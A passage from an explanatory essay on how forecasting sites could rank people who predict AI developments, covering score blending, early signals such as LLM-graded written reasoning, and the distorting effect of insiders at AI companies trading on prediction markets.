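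The formula also assumes that each extra point in a forecaster's general average predicts an extra point in their AI average. If a general average of +12 typically goes with an AI average of only +6, the site should halve everyone's general average before blending. Zoe then overtakes Xenia after about nine independent questions. A site with a long history could estimate both this slope (0.5 in this example) and τ from people who have answered many questions of each kind. The 2022 tournament suggests that the slope may be low, but four related benchmarks aren't enough to establish its value.

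A blended score also gives forecasters like Xenia a reason to avoid AI questions. Her score is highest before she answers any, and each answer at her usual +4 lowers it. If she cares about her rank on the AI leaderboard, she should avoid AI questions, which is the opposite of what the site wants. Requiring a minimum number of AI answers would remove people who answered none, but forecasters like her would still have a reason to stop at the minimum.

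As Wilson reported, the best bots are now statistically level with Metaculus' professionals, but the contests behind that result cover many subjects. Ranking bots on their AI forecasts is limited by the same shortage of independent AI questions as ranking people, though a bot can answer every question a site has.

### Judging forecasters before questions resolve

A leaderboard for AI questions that resolve slowly might have nothing to score for years, so earlier signs of skill would help. One is agreement with forecasters who already have good records. The WOMAC method compares people with the most accurate of the other forecasters, but it uses resolved questions to choose that group. A site could make the same comparison on open questions by using people's general forecasting records to choose the group.

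Ranking people by how close their forecasts are to a comparison group's could promote the wrong people on AI questions. In 2022, an organiser would naturally have picked superforecasters as that group, and they gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Someone who said 1% would have had a squared distance from them of 0.0002, compared with 0.031 for someone who said 20%. AI did reach gold level by 2025, so the person who said 20% had the better Brier score, 0.64 compared with 0.98 (lower is better). Using the experts' 8.6% as the standard would still have favoured the person who said 1%.

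Old forecasts could also be scored against newer ones on the same question. LEAP makes this possible by repeating some questions. Its eighth wave, for example, repeated one from the summer of 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). If the panel's median probability of some milestone by 2030 rises from 20% to 35% in a year, people who said 35% at the start could get provisional credit. That is fair if the panel was responding to real news, but not if it was following a fashion that later reverses.

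A forecaster's revisions are also informative, even before the outcome is known. Someone who expects to believe 35% next year should already say 35%. A single upward revision may just reflect surprising news, but someone who revises in the same direction wave after wave is probably reacting too slowly.

A third way to get an early result is to ask people to predict what other experts will say, but readers easily mistake the answers for forecasts of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report and announcement after a reader found an error involving such a question.

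### What written reasoning reveals

Written explanations are available from the first day. Karvetski and colleagues tested how much they reveal by having GPT-4o score 55,463 explanations from the IARPA tournament on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies, oversimplifying or relying on gut feeling. GPT-4o gave each pattern 0, 1 or 2, and a statistical model combined the scores into one measure of quality. Scoring the whole set cost about $400.

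The quality of a single explanation correlated only weakly (0.19) with the accuracy of the forecast it accompanied. For forecasters who had explained at least ten forecasts in a season, the correlation between average quality and accuracy was 0.51, so quality accounted for about a quarter of the variance in accuracy. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous year was a better predictor than explanation quality. For newer forecasts, made after the model's training data ended, the correlations were only slightly lower, at 0.16 and 0.46.

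Explanation quality was much more useful for identifying weak forecasters than for identifying the best. Karvetski and colleagues sorted forecasters into nine equal groups by explanation quality. Average accuracy rose by 0.24 standard deviations across the bottom three groups, 0.12 across the middle three and 0.08 across the top three. A site could use explanation quality to decide whose early AI forecasts to leave out of a combined forecast, but it would be little help in deciding who deserves first place.

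Human readers' ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with forecasters' accuracy, compared with 0.50 for the automated measure on the same data. The readers favoured long explanations, but length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of individual forecasts.

There are two reasons for caution on AI questions. The tournament's questions were geopolitical, and the measure gives lower scores for extreme confidence and for reasoning from the details of a case instead of from comparable past cases. That scoring works well when the world changes slowly, but in 2022 it could have lowered the score of someone who argued confidently, from the details of how language models were improving, that AI would soon win Olympiad gold.

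The other reason is that people can tailor their explanations to the grader. The tournament's forecasters did not know that a language model would later grade theirs. If a site published such scores on a leaderboard, anyone could ask a chatbot for three paragraphs with a base rate, an opposing argument and a list of conditions that would change the forecast. The explanation would score well whatever probability accompanied it. The scores would stay informative for longer if the site used them privately, for example to choose whom to invite to a panel.

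In these results too, explanations that agreed with teammates' views were among the strongest signs of an accurate forecaster. This supports using agreement as an early signal on geopolitical questions, but it doesn't show that the signal would work when the whole team shares the same mistaken view of how fast a field is moving.

### Insiders at AI companies

The 2025 survey's largest errors were on questions where AI companies have the answers before outsiders do. Staff with access to the accounts would have known that revenue was far ahead of the $16 billion forecast. On Cybench, Epoch AI suggests that respondents overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high hacking scores, a decision companies make internally. Employees can therefore predict some AI outcomes much more accurately than outsiders without being more skilled forecasters.

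Suppose a question asks whether a company will report revenue above some figure. Everyone else says 40%, and an employee who has seen the accounts says 99% from the first day. If the answer is Yes, the employee's Peer score is 100 × ln(0.99/0.40), or about +91. Five such questions give a total of 453. Metaculus divides the total by coverage, with a minimum of 30, so the employee averages 15.1, compared with 14.8 for the community prediction.

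In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering over trades on the prediction market Polymarket. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, he used the account "AlphaRaccoon" to risk about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 on markets related to Google's internal information, and made about $1.2 million. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026) quotes Google as telling reporters that the employee had found the material with "a tool available to all employees". If so, thousands of people could have made the same trades regardless of their judgment, yet a ranking by profit would have shown AlphaRaccoon as an outstanding trader.

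OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company didn't name the person or describe the trades. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events since March 2023, including the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts with no trading history bet $309,486 in total on the right outcome. In December 2025, four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, as The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reported. Such clusters are suspicious but don't prove insider trading, since some people will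 guess a release date correctly by luck or from public hints.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi have courted insiders, arguing that their bets add useful information. This argument has some merit for people who only use the market price, because an insider's bet moves it towards the truth. It doesn't hold for a ranking, because readers use a ranking to decide whom to trust on the next question.

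Requiring a minimum number of questions would keep many insiders off a leaderboard, because they often trade once and stop. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive, a new account bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never traded again. A minimum would not exclude an employee who forecasts regularly and already knows the answers to a few questions each year.

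A site could ask people who forecast AI to name their employer, and exclude from their ranking any question whose answer the employer can decide or learn early. That should remove most of the advantage of inside access, and their forecasts about other companies should still show how good their judgment is. The rule depends on honest disclosure, which a site can check for prize winners but hardly for pseudonymous accounts. Sites could also rank questions about release dates, revenue and company announcements separately from questions about what AI systems will be able to do. That would give outsiders a fairer comparison on capabilities, although lab staff would still see some benchmark results first.
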